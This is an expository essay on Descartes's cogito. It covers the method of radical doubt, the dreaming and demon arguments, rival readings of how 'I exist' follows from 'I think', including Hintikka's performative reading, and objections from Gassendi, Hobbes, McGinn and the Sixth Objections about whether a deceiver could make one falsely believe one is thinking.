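# The cogito and radical doubt: does seeming to think guarantee that one is thinking?

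## What did Descartes doubt, and what did he find he could not doubt?

The *cogito* is the argument "I am thinking, therefore I exist" (in Latin, *cogito, ergo sum*), made by the French philosopher and mathematician René Descartes (1596–1650). Descartes held that a person who sets out to doubt everything can still be sure of it, even if an all-powerful being is trying to deceive them. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether the argument works and, if it does, how much it proves.

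### The method of doubt

Descartes begins *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) by admitting that since his youth he had taken many false things for true and built further beliefs on them. To establish anything lasting in the sciences, he thought, he would have to clear away what he had built once in his life and start again from the foundations. Gary Hatfield, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997), explains that Descartes modelled the book on the spiritual exercises of Jesuit schools like the one he had attended. Descartes wrote it in the first person, and the reader has to take the place of the "I" and do the doubting.

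Descartes withholds assent from any belief that is not completely certain, just as he would from one that is plainly false. Any reason for doubt is enough to set a belief aside, so he does not have to show that it is false, which he might never manage. Since going through his beliefs one by one would take forever, he examines the principles on which the rest depend. In a later reply to a critic, he compared the procedure to tipping out a whole basket of apples for fear that some were rotten, then putting back only the sound ones. Doubting everything together is useful because a belief may seem certain only by relying on another that nobody has tested.

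Some of Descartes's readers found this doubt excessive. His contemporary Pierre Gassendi asked why he could not simply say that his earlier knowledge was uncertain, without pretending that all of it was false. Descartes answered that nobody shakes off the errors of a lifetime so easily. Two centuries later, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that philosophers should not pretend to doubt what they do not doubt in their hearts. Descartes would have partly agreed. He thought that no sane person seriously doubts that the world exists, and he kept the exercise out of daily life, where someone who refused all food because it might be poisoned would be mad. An older version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes doubts that make someone give up a belief from doubts that undermine only its justification. Descartes needs only the second kind.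 I can correctly believe that I am awake and still lack the certainty he wants.

### From the senses to the demon

Descartes begins with the senses, because most of what he believed had come to him through them. They sometimes mislead us about things that are tiny or far away, and he thinks it unwise to trust completely anything that has fooled us even once. But he recognizes that this doubt is weak, because it gives him no reason to question that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe with a sheet of paper in his hands. Denying that would make him like the madmen who insist that they are kings or pumpkins.

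Descartes next considers dreaming. He has often dreamt that he was sitting by the fire in his robe when he was undressed in bed, and he can find no sure mark that separates waking from sleep. The fire, the paper and even his hand may therefore belong to a dream. But he supposes that dreams must draw on something real, just as a painter who invents a satyr combines the limbs of real animals and, however strange the picture, uses real colours. The materials of dreams would include things as simple as shape, number, place and time. Physics, astronomy and medicine become doubtful at this stage because they deal with composite objects. Arithmetic remains certain, because two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep.

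Critics have often objected that the dreaming argument refutes itself, since nobody can compare dreams with waking life without first telling them apart. In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes says that he can also imagine having asleep any experience he ever *thought* he was having awake. This wording escapes the objection because it requires only that we sort our experiences into dreams and waking, and we may sort them badly.

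On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, dreaming gives Descartes a further, deeper doubt. Even if I am awake in the ordinary sense, I may still wonder whether external objects have any more to do with my waking experiences than with my dreams, because in both cases I have the experience but cannot observe the process that produced it. In the Third Meditation, Descartes suggests that some unknown faculty of his own mind might produce all his ideas of outside things, as he had always assumed it did in dreams. Most commentators do not find a separate argument here. Either way, it seems right that we cannot observe how our experiences are produced, and this holds for much besides dreams.

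Descartes found a reason to doubt even that two and three make five. He had long believed that an all-powerful God created him, and such a God could have made everything appear exactly as it does without there being any earth, sky or shapes. And since other people go wrong about things they think they know perfectly, Descartes might go wrong every time he adds two and three or counts the sides of a square. God's goodness does not remove this doubt, because if it ruled out constant error it should also rule out occasional error, and we do sometimes err.

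Descartes argues that an atheist also faces this doubt, because it does not depend on the deceiver's power. Even if no God made him and he came about by fate, by chance or through a long series of events, he could still be mistaken about everything. He reasons that error is a kind of imperfection, so the less powerful his maker, the more probable it is that he is imperfect enough to always go wrong. This inference is open to question, but his rule requires only a reason to doubt, and the possibility that he always goes wrong is one.

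Descartes's doubt is fundamentally about his own mind. Whatever its origin, his mind may have a flaw that makes it err even about what seems most evident. This is the defective-nature doubt, which John Carriero, a commentator on the *Meditations*, calls the "imperfect-nature doubt". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to doubt about a calculator. If I learn that my calculator may be faulty, I have reason to doubt every answer it displays, including the ones that look right, even if I have never caught it in a mistake.

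Descartes introduces the demon only after these doubts, and he gives no new reason for doubt when he does. His difficulty by now is psychological. His old opinions keep coming back because they are familiar and very probable, so he decides to pretend for a while that they are false. To do this, he imagines a malicious demon, all-powerful and cunning, who devotes all its energy to deceiving him. He supposes that sky, earth, colours and sounds are the demon's traps, and that he himself has no hands, eyes or blood. Some commentators treat the deceiving God and the demon as separate hypotheses, but little in the cogito depends on whether they are right.

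Philosophers today usually illustrate radical doubt with a brain in a vat. Scientists have removed a brain from its body and keep it alive, while a computer feeds it the signals it would have received in ordinary life. It might have the experience of walking down a street when there is no street. Much of the scenario's appeal is that it involves nothing supernatural. In its usual form it is milder than Descartes's doubt, because the scientists falsify the signals that reach the brain but don't interfere with its arithmetic. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam has argued that such a brain could not have a true thought that it was a brain in a vat.

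### "I am, I exist"

In the Second Meditation, Descartes looks for one certainty, which he compares to the fixed point Archimedes wanted for moving the earth. He supposes that his senses, memory and body are all illusions. He considers whether a God puts these thoughts into him, but sees no need to think so, since he might produce them himself. That suggests that he is at least something. But he has already denied having a body and persuaded himself that there is nothing in the world, neither sky nor earth nor minds, so he asks whether he too does not exist. He answers that if he persuaded himself of something, he existed. Even if a deceiver is fooling him, he exists, because there is someone to fool. He concludes that "I am, I exist" must be true whenever he says it or thinks it.

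Descartes claims that "I exist" is necessarily true whenever he thinks it, not that he is a being that had to exist. This gives him no comparable certainty about other people, and a reader cannot use it to become certain that Descartes existed. Nor does it tell him what he is. He admits straight afterwards that he does not yet understand this "I", and he allows that it might be the same thing as the body he is treating as unreal. He cannot doubt that he exists while he attends to the thought, but that does not by itself make the thought true. A thinker who takes seriously the possibility that his nature is defective has to distinguish between what he cannot doubt and what is true.

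"I think, therefore I am" comes from Descartes's *A Discourse on Method* (1637), published in French four years before the *Meditations*, where the sentence does not appear. The *Discourse* gives the doubt a single paragraph, which covers the senses, the mistakes people make in simple geometry, and dreams, but not the deceiving God or the demon of the *Meditations*. While trying to think everything false, Descartes noticed that he, who was thinking it, had to be something, and he took "I think, therefore I am" as the first principle of his philosophy. Almost at once he concluded that he was a substance whose whole nature is to think. In the preface to the *Meditations*, he explains that he had been brief because a French book that anyone might pick up had not seemed the place to explain his route at length, in case weaker minds tried to follow it.

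In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes lists the senses, dreams and the all-powerful creator as grounds for doubt, and adds that the less powerful our maker is, the more likely we are to be deceived. He then returns to "I think, therefore I am", and this time explains that the conclusion follows because it is a contradiction to suppose that something does not exist at the very time when it is thinking. In 1637 and 1644 he states premise and conclusion together, while in 1641 he works through the reflection that leads to the conclusion, and names thinking only afterwards, when he asks what he can still say about himself.

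Neither the Latin *cogito* nor the French *je pense* distinguishes "I think" from "I am thinking". The argument needs "I am thinking", because it is meant to make a person sure of existing now. A general habit of thinking would not show that someone is thinking now, just as a smoker may not be smoking at the moment.

Augustine of Hippo had come close to Descartes's argument some twelve centuries earlier. When sceptics asked whether he might be mistaken, he answered in *The City of God* that if he was mistaken, he existed. He used the same reasoning in several other works. When a correspondent pointed the passage out in 1640, Descartes read it in the town library and replied that he was glad of the agreement but had a different purpose, to show that the thinking "I" is an immaterial substance.

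### What counts as thinking

Descartes uses "thinking" to mean much more than reasoning. In the Second Meditation he describes a thinking thing as one that doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills and refuses, and that also imagines and perceives. In the ninth article of the *Principles* he formally defines thought as whatever goes on in us that we are aware of, and he counts it as thought because we are aware of it. Any seeming is therefore thinking in this sense. He tests the definition on "I am walking, therefore I exist". If walking means moving one's legs, the inference fails, because a dreamer can be sure of walking while lying still, and a mind with no body might make the same mistake. If it means the awareness of walking, the inference is safe.

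Hennig's *"Insofar as" in Descartes' Definition of Thought* gives a more literal translation, in which Descartes adds that what happens in us is thought "insofar as there is consciousness of it in us". Hennig reads the definition as placing thought in a larger class of happenings that take time and involve us, which arguably also includes breathing and headaches. The added clause seems to mean that a walk is a thought only so far as the walker is conscious of it, and that the movement of the legs is not part of the thought.

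People now often use "thinking" for the underlying process, meaning the mental or neural operations that produce a thought, a choice or a report, whether or not anyone is aware of them. A woman trying to remember a name might be aware of wanting it, then of a wrong name, and then, some minutes later and in the middle of another task, of the right one. All of these count as thinking in Descartes's wide sense. The search that turned up the name is an underlying process, and it does not count as thinking on his definition because she was not aware of it. The certainty he claims for thinking therefore does not automatically extend to the search.

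This leaves two separate questions. The first is whether it can seem to me that I am thinking when I am not. In the wide sense of "thinking", it seems not, since a seeming is already a thought, and Descartes makes much the same point about seeming to see. If "thinking" means working through a proof, the answer is less clear, because a dreamer may seem to have followed every step and wake to find that there were no steps. The second question is whether the seeming shows how the thinking works. The woman may be certain that the name came to her but wrong about what brought it to mind. Descartes's method gives little help here, but an experimenter can change something that influences what people think or choose, ask them what influenced them, and compare their answers with the influence that was changed.

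## How does "I exist" follow from "I think"?

The "therefore" in "I think, therefore I exist" suggests that Descartes is arguing from a premise to a conclusion. He sometimes encouraged this impression by calling the cogito a piece of reasoning and "I exist" its conclusion. But he also told his critics that he did not deduce his existence by a syllogism, an argument that applies a general rule to a particular case. Some commentators think he was still making an inference. Others think he was reporting something he grasped immediately, or that he proved his existence by an act of thinking.

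### The syllogism

Written out as a syllogism, the cogito looks like this:

1. Whatever thinks exists.
2. I am thinking.
3. Therefore, I exist.

The argument is valid, but line 1 is a general truth that we know by reason, if we know it at all. So is "two and three make five", which Descartes has already set aside as doubtful. Therese Foote, in the student journal *Aporia*, concludes that the demon puts the syllogism in doubt along with every other truth of this kind. Descartes could hardly use the syllogism to reach his first certainty.

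In the Second Replies, which answer objections collected mainly by Marin Mersenne, Descartes denies that "I am thinking, therefore I exist" is a syllogism. Someone who says this, he writes, recognizes his own existence as self-evident "by a simple intuition of the mind". If he were using a syllogism, he would need to know beforehand that whatever thinks exists. Descartes thinks a person first notices that he himself cannot think without existing, and only then forms the general rule.

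Descartes seems to contradict this in the *Principles*, where he says that a person must first know that it is impossible for something to think and not exist. He adds that he had not listed such simple notions because they do not give us knowledge that anything exists. In 1648 he told a young visitor, Frans Burman, that the general rule does come first, but that we usually rely on it without attending to it. That may make his statements consistent, but if the demon might be deceiving me about the rule, my conclusion is still in doubt, even if I rely on the rule without noticing.

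### A single step, grasped all at once

An argument can go straight from "I am thinking" to "I exist" without line 1. Pensler (2017), in *Locating "I think, therefore I am" in the Meditations*, defends this simple reading, which the Descartes scholar Margaret Wilson called "naïve". He takes the Second Replies to be about how the thinker should reason. On his reading, Descartes denies there that the reasoning is a syllogism, but not that it is an argument.

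Elliot Samuel Paul, in *Descartes's Method for Achieving Knowledge*, explains how something can be both an argument and an intuition. In the early *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, Descartes calls it deduction when we infer one thing from another, and intuition when we grasp something all at once. A long proof is a deduction but not an intuition, because by the time we reach the end we have to rely on our memory of the beginning. Descartes advised going through such proofs repeatedly until we hardly need memory. The cogito is short enough that a thinker can hold the premise, the conclusion and the connection between them in mind together without this practice, so it doesn't rely on memory, which a demon could tamper with.

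In the Second Meditation, Descartes writes that if he convinced himself of something, then he existed. Paul notes that scholars disagree about the role of this sentence. Wilson takes it as a second premise, while others take it as a description of the step from premise to conclusion. There is good reason to prefer the latter reading. If every inference needed an extra premise stating that the inference was sound, the longer argument would need another one, and so on without end, as Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895. At some point a reasoner has to see that a conclusion follows without adding another premise.

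A defective mind might seem to "see" that "I exist" follows from "I think" even if it did not. Paul replies on Descartes's behalf that nobody can doubt the step while perceiving it with perfect clarity, but the doubt can return later, when the thinker merely remembers that it once seemed clear. Descartes counts the clear perception as knowledge, though not yet the lasting kind that he hopes to secure by proving that God is no deceiver. On the intuition reading, then, the step is indubitable for as long as the thinker attends to it. Whether that also makes it true depends on the argument about God, which many readers find much less convincing than the cogito.

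### An act that shows that one exists

In the logic that most textbooks teach, it is easy to prove that if *a* thinks, *a* exists. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka argued in 1962 that the proof does not help Descartes. His paper, *Cogito, ergo sum* (1962; Portuguese translation 2021), puts the step in symbols:

B(*a*) ⊃ (∃*x*)(*x* = *a*)

Standard logic can prove that if *a* has a property, such as thinking, then there is something that is *a*, but only because it assumes that every name stands for something that exists. Anyone who puts "I" in place of *a* has therefore already assumed that he exists. If we allow names that stand for nothing, we can no longer prove this. Hintikka observes that Hamlet thought many things, but it does not follow that he existed.

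The Hamlet example is less decisive than it looks, because one can reply that Hamlet never thought anything. Shakespeare wrote a play in which he thinks, and in that play he also exists. Géza Kállay, in *"To be or not to be" and "Cogito, ergo sum"*, an essay on Hamlet and Descartes, finds the philosophers Anthony Kenny's and Fred Feldman's arguments against Hintikka convincing on this point. Logicians who allow empty names disagree about whether "*a* thinks" implies "*a* exists". Some treat every simple statement about something that does not exist as false, so the implication holds. Others let some of these statements be true, so it fails. The example does show that anyone who wants the inference must hold that only what exists can really think, which is line 1 of the syllogism. A defender of the intuition reading can accept this, because on that reading I get the connection from my own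 case and do not need the formula.

Hintikka also rejects a shortcut that resembles Augustine's argument: if I am right that I exist, then I exist, and if I am wrong, I still exist, since someone has to exist in order to be wrong. He compares it with arguing that Homer must have existed because he was either a Greek or a barbarian, and he existed in either case. This argument fails because both options assume that Homer existed. Hintikka agrees that my own existence is a very different matter from Homer's, but he objects that the logical inference does nothing to explain the difference.

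Hintikka explains this using the idea of existential inconsistency. A sentence *p* is existentially inconsistent for a speaker who refers to himself as *a* to utter if and only if "*p*, and *a* exists" is a contradiction. Hintikka's example is Charles de Gaulle, who liked to talk about himself in the third person. "De Gaulle does not exist" is false but not a contradiction, and there is nothing odd about somebody else saying it. It becomes absurd when de Gaulle himself says it. Hintikka calls the absurdity performative because it depends on a particular person making the statement, not on the sentence alone.

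Suppose a woman called Anna says "I do not exist". Her claim is not a contradiction, since it was true of her before she was born. But "I do not exist, and I exist" is a contradiction, so "I do not exist" is existentially inconsistent for Anna to utter. The same holds for every speaker, because "I" always refers to whoever is speaking. "I exist", however, is true whenever anyone says it. Descartes is both speaker and audience, so when he tries to persuade himself that he does not exist, he shows himself by trying that he does.

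In a 1989 chapter, Hintikka compares this with Mark Twain saying "I exist" to someone who doubts his existence. Any other remark from Twain would have worked equally well, and so would any other thought of Descartes's. On this reading, *cogito* refers to the act of thinking that makes Descartes's existence evident to him, and he does not use it as a premise. This reading improves on the syllogism by explaining why the argument works only in the first person, and why Descartes says in the *Discourse* that if he had merely stopped thinking, he would have had no reason to believe that he existed.

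The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied in 1966 that Descartes's text does not support Hintikka. On Frankfurt's reading, Descartes notices that whenever he asks whether he exists, his asking gives him a premise from which his existence follows. Frankfurt also rejected the simple inference reading. He later wrote that if the argument depended on the certainty of "I think", Descartes should at least have claimed in the *Meditations* that "I think" is certain, which he never does. Pensler answers that Descartes relies on that certainty from the First Meditation onwards. When Descartes complains that his old opinions keep coming back, he is making a judgment about his own thoughts, and he could not work through his beliefs and doubt them without being sure what they were. Paul points to the Fourth Meditation, where Descartes looks back and says that his existence followed from the fact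 that he was raising the question, which sounds very much like an inference.

Roger Mitton (1972), in *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"*, objected to the performance reading with the case of a man who records "I do not exist" as part of a taped will. The sentence is no longer absurd when his heirs play the tape after his death. It would be absurd if he said it to them in person, because a person who is speaking now must exist now. Mitton concluded that the performance reading depends on the inference it was supposed to replace.

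A related problem is that saying "I exist" can guarantee that it is true without making the speaker certain of anything, as when a woman mutters it in her sleep. To gain Descartes's certainty, she would have to notice that she was saying or thinking it, and "I am thinking this" would then be something she knows and reasons from. Feldman argued in *On the performatory interpretation of the cogito* (1973) that attempts to repair Hintikka's account in this way bring back parts of the readings it was meant to replace. Hintikka protested that Feldman had distorted his view. He said he had never argued that "I exist" is certain merely because it belongs to the class of self-verifying sentences, and that a good deal more argument was needed to show when and why an existentially inconsistent sentence is absurd to utter.

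Hintikka had already allowed, in a 1963 follow-up paper, that the cogito could be an inference as well as a performance. He suggested that the inference might rest on the absurdity of saying "I think, but I do not exist". But "I do not exist" is absurd to say on its own, so "I think" adds nothing to the absurdity, and it is hard to see why Descartes would have included it. Hintikka seems right about why "I exist" must be true whenever someone thinks it. He is less successful in explaining how the thinker comes to know it, which seems hard to do without the single-step inference.

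### "I walk, therefore I exist"

Pierre Gassendi thought that Descartes had made the cogito needlessly complicated. Since anything that acts exists, he argued, Descartes could just as well have inferred his existence from any other action, such as walking.

Gassendi was right about the logical form. Hintikka's formula is the same whether B stands for thinking or walking, and the syllogism has the same form if we change the verb. Descartes replied that thinking is the only action of his that he is completely certain of. The dreaming walker in the *Principles* shows why only the awareness of walking can serve as the premise. Descartes had made a similar point in a letter of 1638, cited by Pensler, where he said that "I have the opinion that I am breathing, therefore I exist" comes to the same thing as "I am thinking, therefore I exist". This leaves open whether even the awareness could be false.

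Hintikka finds this answer incomplete because it concerns only the premise. It leaves the step to existence the same for walking as for thinking, although Descartes insisted that he was not making an ordinary deduction. The performance reading can also explain the difference between the two. Twain could convince a doubter that he existed by walking into the room, because the doubter could see him. Descartes has to convince himself while he distrusts his senses. Walking would not help him, because he might only be dreaming it.

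In *Ambulo Ergo Sum* (Latin for "I walk, therefore I exist"), Lucy O'Brien (2015) argues that the cogito can give me grounds for thinking that I exist, which is a more modest goal than certainty. Replying to the philosopher John Campbell, she denies that the argument must beg the question. The worry is that I might be entitled to the premise "I am thinking" only if I were already entitled to believe that I exist, in which case the argument would not help anyone who really wondered whether they existed. Many philosophers make the same complaint about G. E. Moore's proof that there is an external world, which begins with Moore holding up his hands.

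O'Brien's defence is based on her account of conscious thinking. She holds that our thoughts depend on us as their subjects, and explores whether this makes us directly aware of ourselves. If it does, I am aware of myself in being aware of my thinking, so I do not have to assume beforehand that I exist. An opponent can deny that being aware of a thought includes being aware of whoever is having it. Much then depends on what entitles me to say "I".

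Asking for good grounds instead of certainty also weakens Descartes's reply to Gassendi. "I am walking" is not certain, because I might be dreaming, but good grounds do not have to be certain, and people normally know whether they are walking. Gassendi's version may therefore give a person some reason to think that she exists. That reason does not withstand the demon hypothesis, however, and Descartes claimed only that thinking has this advantage over walking.

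### Could I be a fictional character?

In *Existence and the Cogito*, the British philosopher Colin McGinn applies the Hamlet problem to the first person, using Sherlock Holmes as his example. Thinking is a real property, and Holmes thinks, but Holmes is not real, so I too might think without being real. My certainty that I think does not rule this out, because I am equally certain that unicorns have one horn, and unicorns do not exist.

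In another essay, *Am I Certain That I Exist?*, McGinn considers a thinker who finds "I think" too uncertain and claims only "I seem to think". He argues that "I exist" does not follow from this, since it can also seem to a fictional character that he thinks. In Jostein Gaarder's novel *Sophie's World*, two characters believe they are real and then discover they are characters in somebody else's book. When a reader replied that he could still be certain of existing in some context, real or fictional, McGinn answered that existence does not vary with context. People can believe in Santa Claus, but there is no context in which Santa Claus exists.

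A defender of the inference can say that Holmes does not think. Conan Doyle only wrote stories in which he does, and "whatever thinks exists" is about real thinking. This protects the rule but moves McGinn's doubt to the premise, because I now have to be sure that my own thinking is real. The best reply seems to be that a fictional seeming is not a seeming. When a novelist writes that the room seemed cold to Sophie, nobody feels cold. If the room really seems cold to me, I am not in Sophie's position. McGinn would object that I am entitled to say only that my seemings seem real. But if they seem real to me, that is another seeming, and the defender needs only one real seeming.

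The intuition reading allows a similar answer. Descartes asks the thinker to attend to her own thinking and see that she could not be doing it without existing. A character does not attend to anything, so the example does not describe someone who grasps the connection and yet does not exist. This will not satisfy a sceptic who wants a sign that distinguishes a thinker from a character, since an author can give a character every word the thinker would use, but the sceptic has still not found a thinker who is mistaken.

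Hintikka thinks the question is who performs the act. His 1989 chapter discusses the title character of Italo Calvino's *The Nonexistent Knight*, who tells Charlemagne that he does not exist. If someone can say this truthfully, it is unclear why Descartes's attempt to think that he does not exist should defeat itself. Hintikka says that everything depends on the precise sense of "exist". In the ordinary sense, the knight did not exist and so never spoke to Charlemagne. Calvino wrote the sentence, which is evidence that Calvino existed.

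## Could a deceiver make me believe falsely that I am thinking?

Even if "I exist" follows from "I am thinking", the conclusion is no more certain than the premise. Descartes told Gassendi that I can infer that I exist from my awareness of walking, but not from walking itself. This assumes that a demon who can make me falsely believe I am walking cannot make me falsely believe I am aware of walking. Descartes defends this assumption in the Second Meditation, shortly after "I am, I exist".

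### Seeming to see

In the Second Meditation, Descartes says that he sees light, hears noise and feels heat, but that all this is false, since he is supposing that he is asleep. Yet he certainly seems to see, to hear and to grow warm, "and this cannot be false". He adds that sense perception, understood strictly as this seeming, is simply thinking.

That last remark relies on Descartes's wide use of the word "thought", which Alanen (2016, *Thought*, in a Cambridge lexicon on Descartes) calls new. In the summary he attached to his Second Replies (in English as *Reasons Which Establish the Existence of God*, Standard Ebooks), Descartes explains that thought includes only what we are *immediately* conscious of. This excludes whatever merely results from our thoughts, such as a deliberate movement of the body.

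Descartes never sets out his reasoning about seeming in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. A deceiver fools me about something only if I believe it, or it seems true to me, and it is false.
2. Believing something is thinking in the wide sense, and so is having it seem true.
3. So whenever a deceiver fools me about anything, I am thinking.
4. Suppose he fools me into believing that I am thinking. By step 1 the belief is false, so I am not thinking. By step 3 I am.
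5. That is a contradiction, so no deceiver can do this, however powerful he is.

The demon can still deceive me about the light, the heat and the century I live in. He can also stop me from thinking, but then I would have no beliefs for him to falsify. A stone, for example, does not think, but it is not mistaken about that, because it has no beliefs. So the argument shows that nobody can be wrong in believing that they are thinking, but it does not show that any particular person has that belief. For instance, it does not establish whether an l-zombie has any beliefs. An l-zombie is an imagined computation that would say "I think, therefore I am" if someone ran it, but that nobody ever runs.

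### How much the argument covers

A judgment is self-verifying if the act of making it makes it true. The clearest example is "I am now judging something." I cannot make this judgment and be wrong, although it is not a necessary truth, since an hour ago I may have been in a dreamless sleep, judging nothing. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that many ordinary judgments about what one is thinking work in a similar way.

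The example works because judging that I am judging is a case of judging. More generally, my belief that I am doing something is guaranteed to be true in this way only if believing is one way of doing it. Believing is one way of thinking in the wide sense, so "I am thinking" meets this condition. Likewise, if it seems to me that things are appearing to me, that seeming is one way for them to appear to me.

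Doubting is slightly different. If I doubt whether I am doubting, then I am doubting, so the doubt defeats itself. But if I believe that I am doubting, I may be wrong. A man who believes he has doubts about his marriage, when he decided months ago to leave, is mistaken about doubting, though he is still thinking.

A deceiver could make me believe falsely that I am thinking if "thinking" meant something narrower than it does for Descartes. Suppose it means reasoning well. A drunk man may be convinced that he is reasoning brilliantly when he is reasoning badly. Or suppose it means running a particular process, such as adding up a column of figures by carrying digits. A demon could give a woman the feeling of having carried every digit and put a total into her head. She would be thinking in Descartes's sense, and the total might even be right, but she would be wrong to believe that she had added,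 because believing that one is adding is not a way of adding.

The same problem affects understanding, which is on Descartes's list of what a thinking thing does. He implies that each activity on the list is as true as the fact that he exists, even if he is always asleep and his maker is doing everything possible to deceive him. But if understanding means getting something right, "I understand" is less certain than "I exist", since people often seem to understand a proof and turn out not to have. To keep understanding on the list, Descartes has to mean only that he seems to understand.

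A critic might object that Descartes succeeds by defining "thinking" so broadly that it covers every mental event. The objection would be fair if Descartes then claimed the same certainty for thinking in a narrower sense. Otherwise the word matters little, because someone who reserves "thinking" for reasoning can restate the conclusion as "something seems to me to be the case", and the demon still cannot make me believe that falsely.

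Descartes may be claiming less in the passage about seeming than he appears to. Lex Newman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, points out that a judgment, for Descartes, requires both a perception by the intellect and an act of assent by the will. A mere seeming involves only the perception, so it cannot be false, because nobody has yet judged anything. Descartes makes the same point about ideas in the Third Meditation, where he says that it is as true that I imagine a chimera as that I imagine a goat, and that I have to guard against error only in judgments.

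On this reading, Descartes has not said that my *judgments* about how things seem to me are infallible. Elsewhere he says that people often misjudge even their own pains, because they confuse the pain with an obscure opinion about something in the place that hurts. Newman's example is a speckled hen. I could easily be wrong in judging that I seem to see 247 speckles, and he thinks the judgment that I seem to see two is of the same kind, only easier to get clear about.

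The step-by-step argument gives the same result. If I judge that I seem to see two speckles, it follows that I am judging, and therefore thinking, but not that I seem to see two speckles. The guarantee covers the fact that I am thinking, but much less of what I might report about that thinking.

### "Not thinking, but merely moving"

In 1641 a group of critics put the doubt to Descartes directly in the Sixth Objections, which the contemporary French translation credits to various philosophers, theologians and geometers. In the exchange between Mersenne and Descartes in *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006), a modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, the critics first argue that Descartes cannot be certain he is thinking unless he knows what thinking is, which he does not know at this point in the *Meditations*. Nor can he know what he is saying unless he knows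 that he knows it, and knows that he knows that, and so on for ever. They conclude that he cannot know whether he exists, or even whether he is thinking.

Descartes grants that nobody can be certain that he is thinking without knowing what thinking is, but he denies that this knowledge requires reflection or proof. It requires only an inner awareness that always comes before reflection and that people cannot help having. Anyone who notices that he is thinking already knows enough about what thinking is to be certain of it, even if he has never asked the question.

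If knowing something always required knowing that one knew it, the regress would leave nobody knowing anything, so this demand is no special threat to the cogito. A four-year-old can know that she is hungry without first establishing that she knows it. Inner awareness of one's thinking does not start a regress either, because Descartes does not treat it as a second judgment about the first thought, which might then need a third to support it.

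Descartes is less convincing about how we know what thinking is. A newborn presumably feels hunger long before she can judge that she is hungry, because the judgment requires some idea of hunger. Similarly, being aware of a thought does not obviously give me the idea of *thinking* that I need to judge that I am doing it. Descartes says that the awareness is innate, and that people who deny having it are full of preconceived opinions and pay more attention to words than to their meanings. This criticizes his opponents more than it answers them. But he may not need the claim about innateness, since the argument from seeming requires only that what I mean by "thinking" includes believing. Someone who used the word to mean the activity of an immortal soul might well believe falsely that he was thinking.

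Thomas Hobbes had already raised a regress of this sort in the Third Objections (Hobbes, Arnauld and Descartes 2006). He held that I can think that I *was* thinking, which is only remembering, but that I cannot think that I *am* thinking, because someone could then ask how I know that I know that I know. If he were right, nobody could judge "I am now thinking", truly or falsely. But the judgment "I am now judging something" can be about itself rather than another thought, so one act is enough. Descartes hardly addressed this point. He seems to have taken Hobbes to be saying that one thought cannot be the thing that has another thought, and he answered that nobody had ever supposed it could.

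Hobbes nevertheless accepted the premise of the cogito. He says that if I think, or have an image, whether awake or dreaming, it follows that I am thinking. He also accepted that I therefore exist, because something that thinks is not nothing. This concession is valuable because Hobbes suspected that the mind is nothing more than movement in parts of the body. He objected only to what Descartes said next about the thing that thinks.

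The critics in the Sixth Objections challenge the premise "I am thinking". They suggest that Descartes may be mistaken when he says this, because he is "not thinking, but merely moving". They ask whether he has analysed the motions of his rarefied matter closely enough to be sure that it is contradictory for thoughts to be reducible to them. A critic today might say that I am not really thinking and that my neurons are just firing.

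The suggestion that my thinking is only movement could mean that no thinking is going on and I mistake movement for thinking. But then I have a false belief, and having a false belief is thinking, whatever I consist of. Or it could mean that thinking is real and consists in movement, in which case I am thinking and the cogito is unharmed. The Second Objections, which Descartes published with his answers in *Objections I and II, and Replies*, keep the two apart. They grant that he has shown that he, a thinking thing, exists, and then ask how he knows that this thinking thing is not a moving body. Descartes answers that in the Second Meditation he did not yet claim to know.

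Descartes goes further in the Sixth Replies, arguing that someone who knows what motion is and notices that he is thinking cannot believe that he is merely moving, because his ideas of thought and motion are quite different. The same man may both think and move, but only in the way that the same animal has both flesh and bones. Shape and motion belong together by nature, since we clearly see that anything that can have a shape can also move, but thought and motion do not.

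The difference between the two ideas shows that noticing my thinking is not the same as noticing a motion, but it does not show that my thinking is not a motion. People had different ideas of lightning and of electricity before they learned that lightning is an electrical discharge. Descartes answers that if I clearly understand two things as independent, God at least could separate them, so they really are distinct. But the lightning example suggests that I can seem to understand as independent two things that are one, and a thinker who has only reached the Second Meditation is not yet entitled to rely on God. So the reply defeats the claim that I am not thinking, but is much weaker against the claim that thinking is something bodily. It also does not answer the illusionists, who accept that things seem to us in various ways but deny that the seeming has the felt quality most people take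 it to have.

### Infallible, indubitable, justified, known

If the argument from seeming works, the belief that I am thinking cannot be false. It does not follow that I cannot doubt it, that I have good reason to hold it, or that I know it, because a belief can have one of these four properties without the others.

Suppose a man believes that he is thinking because his horoscope says that Leos will do a lot of thinking today. His belief is infallible, since he could not hold it without thinking. But the horoscope is a terrible reason for it, and he would have believed the horoscope just as readily if it had said that Leos would come into money. Similarly, a gambler who decides that 1,000,003 is prime because it is the number on his lottery ticket cannot be wrong, since the number is necessarily prime, but he still has no reason to think so.

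Unlike the man with the horoscope, a person with good grounds presumably notices his own thinking, and perhaps also sees that his believing makes the belief true. The inner awareness described in the Sixth Replies is meant to provide these grounds. Infallibility alone cannot provide them, just as muttering "I exist" in one's sleep does not make one certain of existing.

A belief that a person is unable to doubt can still be false, as when a mother cannot doubt the innocence of her guilty son. Descartes has a better kind of conviction in mind, one that comes from seeing a contradiction in the alternative, but he faces a similar gap between conviction and truth. In the Second Replies he imagines someone objecting that a thing of which we are perfectly convinced might appear false to God or to an angel, and so be false, absolutely speaking. He asks why that should bother us when we do not have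 the smallest suspicion of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reading takes him to be conceding that the knowledge he wants is compatible with error. Whatever he meant, the worry does not apply to "I am thinking", because believing that I am thinking is itself thinking, and an angel who could see that I held the belief would see that it was true.

People can deny even an infallible belief. The Sixth Objections warned that if animals do everything by mechanism, many people will say that human beings have no minds either. Descartes replied that anyone who says this used to believe that animals think and that he works in the same way as they do. When he learns that animals do not think, he would rather deny that he thinks than give up the likeness. Descartes found this bizarre and doubted that there were many such people. But a demon could make me believe falsely that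 I am *not* thinking, even though he could never make me believe falsely that I am. Descartes would say that I had failed to attend to my own thinking. That is probably true, but it means that the belief that I am thinking is indubitable only for those who attend to their thinking.

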